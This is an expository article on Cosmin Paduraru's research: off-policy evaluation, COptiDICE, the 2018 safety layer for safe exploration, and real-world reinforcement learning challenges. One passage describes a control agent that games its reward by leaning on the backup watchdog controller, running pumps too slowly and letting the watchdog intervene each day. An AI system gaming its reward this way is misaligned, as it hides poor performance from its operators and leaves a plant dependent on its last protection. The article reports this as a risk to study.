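# Cosmin Paduraru's work on safe exploration and constrained reinforcement learning

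## Background and early work: judging a policy before it runs

Cosmin Paduraru (spelled Păduraru in his early papers) is a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He works on applied reinforcement learning, mostly on controlling physical systems more efficiently. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial, error and reward. The agent's errors are harmless in a video game but can damage equipment in a cooling plant. Much of the research Paduraru has co-written is about how to benefit from a learned controller while avoiding the harm its mistakes could do.

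Paduraru studied computer science at the University of Bucharest and took a master's degree at the University of Alberta under Vadim Bulitko and Rich Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In 2007 he began a doctorate at McGill University in Montreal under Doina Precup, and Joelle Pineau became his co-supervisor a few years later. Precup now heads Google DeepMind's Montreal office, according to her profile by Mila, the Montreal AI institute. Paduraru then did a postdoc in mining engineering at McGill before joining DeepMind.

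The evidence for Paduraru's views is almost entirely technical. His page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists about twenty papers from 2005 to 2025, all co-authored. They include work on magnetic control of fusion reactors, faster sorting algorithms and, most recently, training language models to correct their own answers. He seems to have given no published talk or interview on AI risk or governance. Claims in the papers belong to all the co-authors, so they are weak evidence of his personal position on AI safety.

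### The decision problem and its limits

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (in a cooling plant, the temperatures and flows), takes an action $a$ (a pump speed) and receives a reward $r$ (for example, minus the energy used). The next state depends on the current state and action, with some randomness. The return is the sum of the rewards, and many authors discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is its average return.

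A plant also has limits. The standard way to include them is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. Besides the reward, each action incurs one or more costs $C_k$, and each cost has a threshold $\hat c_k$. The agent's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{C_k}(\pi) \le \hat c_k \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $V_R$ is the expected reward and $V_{C_k}$ the expected cost over the long run.

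A limit on average cost still allows violations at individual steps. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the cooling water is too warm and 0 otherwise, and the threshold on the average cost is 0.1. A policy that overheats the water on one step in ten satisfies the constraint, even if all the bad steps are consecutive. A state-wise constraint, which must hold at every step, rules out all of them. Cumulative limits suit things that add up, such as wear and energy use, but not cases where a single violation can break something.

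### Estimating a value from another policy's data

Before letting a new policy control a plant, an operator wants to know how well it will perform and what costs it will incur. Running the policy would show this, but it could also cause the harm the operator is trying to avoid. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018) point out in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* that in fields such as finance and healthcare, deploying a policy without an accurate estimate of its performance could be costly, unethical or even illegal. The operator does, however, have logs from the old controller. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new policy's value from data produced by a different policy, called the behaviour policy $b$.

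Importance sampling does this by reweighting. Each logged run gets a weight equal to the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one, multiplied up over the steps:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}|s_{i,t})}\right) \times (\text{return of run } i).$$

Runs that the new policy would often produce count for more, and the estimate is right on average, but the weights are products over steps and can become very large. Suppose the old controller switches a certain pump off with probability 0.1 at each step and the new policy does so with probability 0.9. A run with five such steps in a row has a weight of $9^5 = 59{,}049$. The old controller produces such a run only once in 100,000 tries, while the new policy produces one 59% of the time. If these runs earn a return of 1 and all others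 earn 0, the true value is 0.59. With 10,000 logged runs, about nine times in ten the logs will contain no such run and the estimate will be 0. Otherwise it will be 5.9 or more, at least ten times too high. Because an operator has only one set of logs, these errors don't cancel as they would over many sets.

A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. The estimate then stays within the range of the logged returns, but this introduces some bias.

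Learning a model avoids the weights. For every state and action, the analyst counts how often each next state followed and averages the rewards, then calculates the new policy's value in this estimated system by working backwards from the last step. The errors in this method come from gaps in the logs, because the analyst has to fill in a default for any action that was never taken in a given state.

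Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. For a single decision the estimate is

$$\hat V(s) + \frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}\left(r - \hat R(s,a)\right),$$

the model's prediction plus a weighted correction for the amount by which the model missed the observed reward. If the model is right, the correction averages out to zero. If the model is wrong but the action probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. One of the two ingredients may fail. When both are poor the combination has little to offer.

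Evaluating a new policy from logs requires assumptions about how the data was collected. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes positivity and sequential exchangeability among them. Positivity means that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one would take. Sequential exchangeability means roughly that no unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and the results. A human operator who opens a valve after hearing an odd noise violates exchangeability, because the noise is not in the data.

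### The doctoral papers

The first paper that dblp lists for Paduraru, a 2005 collaboration with Precup, Sutton and others, is about off-policy learning. He also wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, *Off-policy evaluation in Markov decision processes* (2013), under Precup at McGill. Two workshop papers from his doctoral years approach the problem in different ways.

In the earlier paper, *A Framework for Computing Bounds for the Return of a Policy*, first presented at a workshop in 2011, Păduraru, Precup and Pineau (2012) aim for guarantees by calculating bounds on the return instead of a single best guess. They assume a fixed number of steps, continuous states and some limit on how far the state can move in one step. The method divides the state space into regions, gives each region a constant bound and works backwards from the final step. For a lower bound, it adds the worst possible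 reward in a region to the worst bound among the regions the system could reach next. The limits on movement can come from prior knowledge, either alone or combined with data.

The authors worked the framework out for Lipschitz continuity, the assumption that similar situations lead to similar next states, with a known limit on how much those states differ. They showed that earlier bounds by Raphael Fonteneau and colleagues are a special case, and that other choices within the framework give better bounds. For safety, a lower bound on the return is more useful than an average, but it requires a lot of data. Wherever the logged data is sparse, the bound has to be based on the worst case, so in a large state space it can easily be too low to be useful.

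The other paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Off-policy Learning in Discrete MDPs* (Păduraru, Precup and colleagues, 2012), compares five estimators on problems where the right answer was available. Two use importance sampling on whole runs, one with the normalisation described above and one without. Two are per-step versions, which the paper introduced in that form. They weight each decision separately and chain the estimates from state to state. The fifth is the learned model.

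The main test case was duck hunting. It used a population model that D. R. Anderson built in 1975 from real data on mallards. The state is the number of adult birds and the number of ponds, the action is the share of birds to harvest, and the reward is the size of the harvest. The authors reduced the model to 64 states. Their logged policy, "discourage hunting", allowed no harvest with probability 0.8 and a 30% harvest with probability 0.2. One target policy, "encourage hunting", reversed those probabilities. Another allowed more hunting only when birds and ponds were plentiful.

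Over consecutive years of harvesting, the weight quadruples each year and exceeds a trillion after twenty. Without normalisation, both forms of importance sampling had very large variance beyond a horizon of a few steps, even for the target policy that visited much the same states as the logged one. Of the three remaining methods, normalised weighting of whole runs had the largest error in every setting. It did worst on "encourage hunting", which reduces the population to levels that the logged policy seldom reaches. Păduraru and colleagues found this notable because analysts of clinical trials commonly use whole-run weighting. Those trials often have only two or three stages, though, and the choice of method matters less over such a short horizon.

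The normalised per-step estimator did well throughout. The learned model beat it in one case, where the model's default reward for unseen state-action pairs was 0. Under "encourage hunting" the ducks nearly die out, so the true rewards are also close to 0 and the default happened to be a good guess. With a default of 10, the model did noticeably worse. Further tests on randomly generated problems showed the same weakness. With 500 logged transitions, the model's bias rose steeply as the number of available actions grew, because more actions leave more state-action pairs unseen. With 2,000 transitions the effect mostly disappeared.

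The study ran entirely in simulation, which the paper lists as a limitation. Checking an estimate requires knowing the new policy's true value, and in wildlife management, finding that out could mean applying the policy for decades.

### The same problem at DeepMind

By 2020, neural networks had replaced the tables of 64 states, and offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy purely from logs, had become popular. Training depends on hyperparameters, settings such as network size and learning rate, which researchers normally choose by running each resulting policy. Without access to the system, they have to estimate from the logs how well each policy would perform, which is the same problem of off-policy evaluation.

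Paine and Paduraru were joint first authors of *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They and their colleagues trained 256 policies per task on simulated control problems, ranked them using only logged data, and then ran them all to check the ranking. Training each policy also produced a value function, and these functions overestimated the policies' value on every task. On the humanoid tasks, the overestimation reversed the order, so the worst policies, which came from an algorithm that freely optimises against its own value estimates, looked best.

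The remedy was to re-estimate each policy's value with fitted Q evaluation. This method holds the policy fixed and trains a network $Q$ until $Q(s,a)$ matches the observed reward plus the discounted $Q$ of the next state and the action the policy would take there. It needs neither importance weights nor a model of the system, both of which are hard to get right with camera images and continuous actions. The rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks for algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour, but it stayed low on the humanoid tasks for the algorithm that optimised freely. The paper's conclusion was optimistic overall, but it left open how to choose the settings of fitted Q evaluation itself.

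A benchmark published the next year gives reason to temper that optimism. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021), which Paduraru co-authored, compared eight implementations of the main methods, including networks that learn the system's dynamics "similar to" his 2007 work. No method came near perfect performance on any measure. The rank correlation was 0.69 on one group of tasks, where the logs covered the possibilities well and the candidate policies were derived from those same logs. It fell to 0.25 on the other group, where the logs came from sources such as random exploration and human demonstrations, and the candidates were trained separately.

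The two papers are compatible. The high correlations in the 2020 paper were for policies trained on the same logs used to evaluate them, with algorithms that discourage straying from the logged behavior. An operator who wants a modest improvement on the existing controller is in that position, while one who wants a radically different way to run the plant is closer to the 0.25 result. The benchmark also gives the second operator no single method to rely on. Learned models and fitted Q evaluation clearly beat importance sampling on the first group, but importance sampling ranked policies better than one version of fitted Q evaluation on the second.

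Estimates that put policies in the right order are enough to pick the best one, but checking a policy against a cost limit is harder because the estimated cost itself must be accurate, or at least not too low. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with an algorithm that learns a policy for a CMDP from logs alone. For each logged state and action, the algorithm estimates a ratio $w(s,a)$, which is the pair's long-run frequency under the best permitted policy divided by its frequency in the data. A penalty discourages large departures from the data. The average of $w(s,a)\,C(s,a)$ over the logs then gives an estimate of the policy's cost.

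Holding that estimate below the threshold turned out to be insufficient. A finite log gives an imperfect estimate, and in the authors' tests the resulting policies frequently broke the limit when they ran. COptiDICE therefore constrains a pessimistic figure. It looks for a reweighting $\tilde p$ of the logged data $d_D$ that makes the cost as high as possible,

$$\max_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\left[w(s,a)\,C(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, d_D) \le \epsilon,$$

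with a further condition that keeps the reweighted data consistent with the way states follow one another. The policy has to keep this inflated cost below the threshold. A larger $\epsilon$ permits a larger distortion and so gives a more cautious policy.

COptiDICE was tested on 10,000 randomly generated problems with a cost threshold of 0.1. In one version, the policy that produced the logs had a cost of 0.09, within the limit, and in another it had a cost of 0.11, above it. The second version is more revealing because the usual advice in offline learning is to stay close to the data, which here came from a policy that broke the limit. All the comparison methods violated the limit severely. COptiDICE generally met it, but gave up some reward when the logs were small. It was also more reliable than the alternatives on simulated walking robots and similar tasks.

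This is good evidence that pessimism about costs helps, but it is not a guarantee. Someone has to choose $\epsilon$, and no one can tell from the logs alone whether the choice was cautious enough. The constraint also applies to average cost, so it permits the unbroken stretch of warm water described earlier. For limits that must hold at every step, DeepMind researchers had already tried the 2018 safety layer, whose training does not depend on which policy produced the data.

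### Off-policy evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing methods in COptiDICE's family. In *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) consider these methods particularly useful for constrained problems because one procedure both maximises return and estimates costs. Other work addresses larger state spaces. *Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that evaluates a policy and selects the relevant state features at the same time.

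The question that Paine and Paduraru left open in 2020, how to tune the evaluator, is still open. In October 2026, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, called it a central challenge. In ordinary machine learning, one checks predictions against held-out data. Here the thing to predict is the long-run return of a policy that nobody has run, and no held-out log contains it. The error in predicting one step ahead is an unreliable substitute. When the system is random, the squared error also includes the variance of what happens next, which adds a different amount for each candidate evaluator, so the one with the smallest error may not be the most accurate.

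They propose a tournament that tests each candidate value function for violations of the equation the true one must satisfy, using its differences from the other candidates to decide where to look. The test requires only averages over held-out data. They prove that, under stated conditions, the winner's error is close to that of the best candidate, though this guarantee is of limited use if all the candidates are bad. On the 2021 benchmark, the simplest version performed about as well as an earlier tournament method, and on a simulated hopping robot it was often more accurate.

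Researchers still have few true answers to test these methods against. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) notes that ordinary logs lack the outcomes of actions nobody took, which is why researchers validate the methods on synthetic or partly synthetic problems, much as Paduraru and his co-authors did with the ducks.

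## The 2018 safety layer: correcting each action during learning

A limit that must hold at every step applies to each action separately, including those an agent takes before it has learned anything. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) aimed for zero violations throughout learning. Paduraru is the fifth of the paper's six authors. One of their examples is data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must always stay below fixed thresholds.

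The goal would be easier to reach if the agent chose from a short list of actions, because a program trained on old data could remove the unsafe ones. Pump speeds and motor forces can't be listed this way because they vary continuously.

A common way to discourage unsafe behaviour is reward shaping, which here means subtracting a penalty from the reward when the agent comes near a limit. This can't prevent every violation because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, the agent has to break the limit enough times for the penalty to affect its estimates of the actions that led there. Starting the penalty some distance inside the limit gives an earlier warning, but an untrained agent can still go straight through the warning zone.

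### Predicting one step ahead

The authors' solution is to give the agent a little knowledge before it starts. They call each limited quantity, such as a temperature, a safety signal, and they fit a model of how an action changes it over one step:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current reading and $s'$ is the next state. The vector $g(s)$ has one entry for each component of the action, giving how much that component raises the signal. A small neural network computes $g$ from the state, so the effect of opening a valve can depend on how warm the water already is, but for any given state the prediction is linear in the action. Training minimises the squared prediction error over recorded steps.

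Those records can come from any controller, even one whose action probabilities are unknown, such as a human operator or legacy software. The one-step model requires no importance weights because it does not estimate a policy's long-run value.

The model needs varied training data. When Dalal and colleagues held one random action fixed for a whole episode instead of choosing a new one at each step, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Logs from a steady, cautious controller may therefore be poor training data. Dalal and colleagues left testing on realistic logs to future work.

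### Finding the nearest safe action

The safety layer is a calculation that runs after the policy has chosen an action $\mu$. It looks for the action closest to $\mu$ that keeps the predicted signal at or below the limit $C$:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a-\mu\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + g^\top a \le C.$$

If $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies on the boundary, where $c + g^\top a = C$. The shortest route to that boundary runs at right angles to it, along $g$, so the answer has the form $a^* = \mu - \lambda g$ for some positive number $\lambda$. Substituting this into the boundary equation gives $c + g^\top\mu - \lambda\, g^\top g = C$, and therefore

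$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top \mu + c - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g.$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. The maximum with zero covers the case where there is none.

Suppose the signal is $c = 0.6$, the limit is $C = 1.0$, the slopes are $g = (1, 0.5)$ and the policy outputs $\mu = (0.4, 0.2)$. The predicted signal is $0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1$, which is 0.1 over the limit. Since $g^\top g = 1.25$, $\lambda = 0.1/1.25 = 0.08$. The corrected action is $(0.4 - 0.08,\ 0.2 - 0.04) = (0.32, 0.16)$, and its predicted signal is $0.6 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 1.0$, which is at the limit.

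When there are several limits, the layer calculates a $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. The procedure takes about three lines of code. An earlier approach used a network that took both state and action as inputs, and it had to search iteratively for a safe action at every step. It worked but was slow and needed careful tuning.

### The experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two Ball tasks, one in one dimension and the other in three, the agent sets a ball's velocity to follow a target that jumps every two seconds. In two Spaceship tasks, the agent fires thrusters to reach a target, either in a corridor between two walls or in a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a wall ends the episode. The researchers chose velocity control to resemble heat transfer and thrust control to resemble pumping masses of water.

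For each task, they trained the one-step model on 1,000 episodes of random actions. A network with ten hidden neurons was enough. They then trained the agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value, and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. They compared the safety layer with plain DDPG and with reward shaping, which penalized the agent for coming within a set distance of the wall. They tried six such distances, from 0.08 to 0.23.

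With the layer, no violations occurred in any task or seed. Under every version of reward shaping, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, with no clear pattern in which margin worked best. The layer also sped up learning. On the Ball tasks, reward shaping improved on plain DDPG, but the layer gave the highest return and reached it much sooner. On the Spaceship tasks, learning converged only with the layer. The ship earns its 1,000 points only on reaching the target, and an agent that keeps hitting walls rarely gets there. Reward shaping lowered performance on these tasks, driving returns far below zero.

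The comparison slightly favors the layer. Reward shaping was tested with a tuned margin but only one penalty size per domain, and the layer also had the benefit of the pre-training data. Still, a better-tuned penalty would probably have reduced the violations without eliminating them, for the reason given earlier.

Later work suggests that the faster learning may not carry over to harder tasks. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, studied what they call action aliasing, in which the correction turns many unsafe actions into the same safe one. In the worked example, a proposal of $(0.5, 0.25)$ also becomes $(0.32, 0.16)$. The agent gets the same reward for both proposals, so it can't learn from the reward that one was closer to safe.

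The damage depends on where the correction is applied. In the 2018 design it is the last layer of the policy, so the training signal passes back through it and loses any component along $g$. The alternative is to treat the correction as part of the environment, so that the agent has to learn its effect from experience. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two on four simulated tasks, including a quadrotor and a building's energy system. For policies that output a single action, as DDPG's do, correcting inside the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some runs never converged. Penalizing the distance between the proposed and corrected actions largely fixed this. With the better of two such penalties, correcting inside the policy matched or beat the alternative on every task, though it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Most of that time went to a general-purpose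 solver, which the 2018 formula doesn't need.

### What "zero violations" counts

The published violation counts exclude pre-training, in which each of the 1,000 random episodes ended at a time limit or when the object crossed a boundary. The counts come from evaluation episodes, one after each training episode, and use the real boundary instead of the tighter one given to the layer. In the Ball tasks, the walls are at 0 and 1 while the layer's limits are at 0.1 and 0.9, so a ball at 0.95 has passed the layer's limit without counting as a violation.

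On a real plant, random actions would be the riskiest part of the procedure. "Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces" relies here on the conservative conventional controller that takes over in many industrial systems when a warning is triggered. In the paper's analogy, the end of an episode represents such a takeover. The paper suggests giving the agent a lower temperature limit than the operator's own, so that the conventional controller takes over before the operator's limit is reached. A "violation" is then a switch to a less efficient controller, and the paper describes the layer's contribution partly as lower operating costs from fewer switches. This claim is more modest than never breaking a constraint, and more believable, because the conventional controller provides the final protection.

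*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists the 2018 method among those that are unsafe during training and produce safe policies only after training converges. This is wrong about the experiments reported in the 2018 paper, whose main result was avoiding violations during training. The description is fair if training includes the random episodes.

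Part of the disagreement comes from what each agent can observe. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume that their agent receives only a yes-or-no signal of failure, and note that it must therefore fail a few times to learn anything. The safety layer uses measurements such as distance or temperature, which show danger long before failure. In principle, an operator could fit the one-step model on small random adjustments made well inside the limits, but it would then have to extrapolate to states near them, where its accuracy matters most.

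The model may also go out of date as the agent's behaviour changes. Dalal and colleagues tried updating it during learning and saw no benefit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the layer for simulated driving in *SafeRL-Kit*. They trained the model alongside the policy because they expected the agent to reach situations unlike those in the old data. They also added a warm-up period to avoid meaningless corrections from a model that had barely started learning. This leaves the agent without the layer's protection at the start, when its policy is worst.

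### When no safe action exists

The formula always returns an action, but the machine may be unable to perform it. For example, a single thruster might have a range from −1 to 1, with a signal at 1.3, a limit of 1.0 and a slope of 0.1. The formula returns −3, but even at full reverse (−1) the predicted signal is 1.2, still over the limit.

Inertia makes such situations more likely. With $a = 0$ the one-step model predicts no change in the signal, yet a spaceship coasting towards a wall with its engines off keeps getting closer. The paper therefore adds a margin to the limit, so that the layer starts correcting a few steps before contact. The margin was 0.1 in the Ball tasks and 0.05 in the Spaceship tasks, where the corridor had a width of 1. These values worked, but the paper gives no rule for choosing them. A heavier or faster system would need a wider margin, while a cooling plant with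 a wide margin would use extra energy to stay colder than necessary.

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, showed that the layer, which assumes a safe action exists, can fail when there is none. They extended it to three simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding, and replaced the formula with a numerical solver. Under normal conditions there were no collisions. When they added a random disturbance after every step, there were about 112,000 collisions over 8,000 training episodes with the layer, compared with about 195,000 without it. In 56.7% of episodes, the solver had encountered situations where no action was permitted, and the layer could not step in.

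Their remedy was to let each limit $j$ stretch by an amount $\epsilon_j$ at a price:

$$\min_{a,\epsilon}\ \|a-\mu\|^2 + \rho \sum_j \epsilon_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_j + g_j^\top a \le C_j + \epsilon_j,\ \ \epsilon_j \ge 0.$$

If the penalty $\rho$ is high enough, the layer picks the same action as before whenever a safe one exists. When none exists, it picks an action that breaks the limits only slightly. This cut collisions under disturbance to about 3,900. Results were similar when the agents started in unsafe positions, although the softer version earned noticeably less reward there. Neither version brings violations back to zero. The algorithm also adds exploratory noise after the correction, so the action that runs differs slightly from the corrected one.

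### Two limits at once

The closed form assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Suppose there are two signals, both at 0 with limits of 1, and each depends on one component of the action, with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 1)$. The policy proposes $\mu = (2, 1.5)$. The formula gives $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, and the layer applies only the larger correction. The result is $(1, 1.5)$, which still breaks the second limit, whereas the correct action is $(1, 1)$.

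Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for an object avoiding obstacles, because usually only one obstacle is closest, and they report no trouble near corners. For other systems, they propose a joint model that treats several constraints as one, for instance by predicting the distance to the nearer of two walls. They tried this with two constraints on their simplest task and got similar results, but left larger groups for future work.

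The joint model does not fully fix the problem in the example above. The larger of the two signals after one step is the larger of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which no linear function can match. A least-squares fit to random actions spread evenly around zero gives $g = (0.5, 0.5)$. The layer then changes $(2, 1.5)$ to $(1.25, 0.75)$, which now breaks the first limit.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, developed a more careful version of the same idea. They give each constraint a safety margin $h_i$, positive when the system is safe, and combine the margins into

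$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \sum_{i=1}^{I} e^{-\kappa h_i}.$$

This smooth function never exceeds the smallest margin and falls below it by at most $\ln I/\kappa$, so keeping $h$ positive keeps all $I$ margins positive. The closed form applies because there is now only one constraint. A simulated agent avoiding three obstacles had no violations in 1,000 training episodes. With 30 constraints, each step took 0.043 seconds, against 0.40 for a fast numerical solver. However, the guarantee requires known equations of motion, which the 2018 method was designed to do without. The guarantee also does not yet account for actuator limits.

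For small problems, the 2018 paper mentions another option, which is to try every combination of constraints that could be binding. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) do this in *CALOS* for a simulated quadrotor with five constraints. Its torque has three components, so at most three independent constraints can bind together, leaving 26 combinations to check. With a tilt limit of 60 degrees, the quadrotor had no violations on the flight path used in training. When it started far from that path, it rolled as far as 99.9 degrees and stayed over the limit for up to nine steps in a row, even though the solver always found a permitted torque. The calculation places no bounds on torque, so the result may have exceeded what the motors could supply.

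### Effects that take longer

A one-step check also assumes that actions have their effects quickly. For costs that build up over time, Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, adapt the layer to the cumulative limits of a CMDP. They start from a policy $\pi_B$ that meets the limit and divide its unspent budget among the steps. Each new action must satisfy

$$\left(a - \pi_B(s)\right)^\top g_L(s) \le (1-\gamma)\left(d_0 - D_B\right),$$

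where $d_0$ is the total budget, $D_B$ is the expected discounted cost of $\pi_B$, and $g_L$ measures how the long-run cost changes with the action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a budget of 100 and an expected cost of 60, an action may add up to 0.4 to the predicted long-run cost. The constraint is again linear in the action, so almost the same formula solves it. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) also reuses the 2018 proof for a limit on cumulative cost.

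On simulated running and gathering tasks, the method of Chow and colleagues quickly brought costs below the threshold. In a simulated navigation task, where the cost was the energy of collisions, every algorithm they tested finished above the threshold. They then ran a policy on a 150-kilogram robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office and avoided people walking there. They state that the method has no provable guarantee, because $g_L$ comes from a learned estimate of long-run cost that may be wrong. The one-step model has errors too, but an operator can check its predictions against the next sensor reading.

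A walking robot that stumbles may not fall until several steps later, when no single correction can save it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore look ahead over an intermediate period of $H$ steps. They train a group of networks, called critics, to predict whether the robot will stay up for that period, and replace the safety signal with a cautious average of the predictions. They compute the correction with the 2018 formula, adding a term to the denominator that makes the correction smaller when the critics disagree.

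On a simulated four-legged robot facing pushes and uneven ground, this method prevented more falls than a one-step safety layer. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. At 50 steps, the critics were harder to train and the layer intervened too often, which reduced the return and sometimes the success rate. The critics have to learn from failures, and Ju and colleagues store these separately so that training still includes them once falls become rare. These falls are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would be the violations that Dalal and colleagues set out to avoid.

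## 2019 to 2021: real-world difficulties and robust constraints

The safety layer dealt with one obstacle to running a learning agent on a real machine. A year later, *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine such obstacles. Hester had worked on the safety layer with Paduraru, but Paduraru was not an author of this workshop paper. He joined for the expanded version, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), which added the experiments. The journal *Machine Learning* published the expanded version under the workshop paper's main title (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021), with Paduraru as fifth of seven authors, so readers could easily credit him with the original list by mistake.

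The nine challenges come from the authors' own experience of applying reinforcement learning to real systems:

1. learning on a live system from limited data
2. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
3. large numbers of measurements and controls
4. constraints that the agent should never, or only rarely, break
5. incomplete information about a system that is random or changes over time
6. several competing goals, or a poorly specified reward
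7. choosing actions quickly enough
8. learning from fixed logs
9. explaining the policy to the system's operators

### Agents that don't know their limits

Constraints are hard to learn from logged data because a well-run plant rarely breaks them. If the water never overheated, every logged cost is zero, so the costs don't show what temperature is unsafe. COptiDICE's pessimistic reweighting can't help, because reweighted zeros are still zero. Raw measurements such as temperatures, which the safety layer uses, are more informative, but someone still has to specify the limit.

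Both papers report that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. A human operator may know not to switch a pump on and off every minute, so nobody writes the rule down, but a reward based only on energy gives an agent no incentive to follow it. The workshop paper recommends working closely with the system's owners when setting rewards and constraints. For limits that are not absolute, it mentions methods that learn a policy for each possible level of the limit, so that the owner can see how much performance would improve if the limit were relaxed slightly.

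Both papers also discuss the conventional backup controller, which they call a watchdog. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the agent should not explicitly rely on it. The expanded paper adds that the agent itself has to be aware of the constraints, or it may find solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". Suppose an agent saves energy by running the pumps too slowly. The water warms up, the watchdog cools it and hands back control, and the agent slows the pumps again. If the reward leaves out the watchdog's energy use, this cycle looks like good performance. The plant then depends on its last protection every day, so a fault in the watchdog becomes much more dangerous. Neither paper tests this argument experimentally, but it follows from training an agent to maximize reward.

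### The benchmark

To measure the effects of these difficulties, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built the realworldrl-suite, an open-source extension of DeepMind's standard set of simulated control tasks. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020) explained in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* that the suite was meant to let researchers improve algorithms without slow and expensive experiments on real systems. It covers every challenge except explainability, which is hard to define.

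The authors tested two algorithms that were then among the best for continuous control. D4PG is a successor to DDPG, the algorithm used in the safety-layer experiments. DMPO gives more weight to actions with a high estimated value, then trains its policy network to match the reweighted choices. The four tasks were to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart ("cartpole"), and to make a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. Each algorithm trained for 30,000 episodes per task with 5 random seeds. The maximum return is 1,000.

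Some of the difficulties did little harm on their own. Adding inputs of pure noise slowed learning somewhat but barely changed the final result. Delaying rewards did not significantly reduce returns until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid task. Delayed observations and actions did more harm.

The authors then combined the difficulties at three levels. In the easy version, actions and observations arrive 3 steps late and rewards 10 steps late. There is slight noise, each sensor has a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a step, the machine's dimensions vary a little between episodes, and the agent receives ten meaningless extra inputs. Each of these had left performance close to the best possible when it was the only difficulty. Together they had a large effect on D4PG's average return:

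| Setting | Cartpole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added difficulties | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1.3 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1.3 |

DMPO did slightly worse in the easy setting, where its return on the humanoid task fell from 788 to 1.3. Learning from logged data was harder still, and neither of the two offline algorithms tested reached a reasonable level on cartpole or the walker with data from the easy combination.

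These figures show that testing difficulties separately can badly underestimate their joint effect. Reinforcement learning may still be able to handle the combination, since the paper describes its agents as naive learners not designed for these conditions. It also mentions remedies it did not test on the combined tasks, such as giving the agent its recent history so it can learn the delays.

The combined test also leaves out safety constraints. A separate experiment covers them, with limits on quantities such as the cart's position and acceleration, but the agent ignores the limits and the authors only count how often it breaks them. As expected, the count rises as the limits tighten. The counts are useful for setting the difficulty of future tests, but they give little evidence of how well an agent that took the limits into account could respect them.

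One further experiment did give the agent a reason to try. Its reward at each step was

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\, r_c,$$

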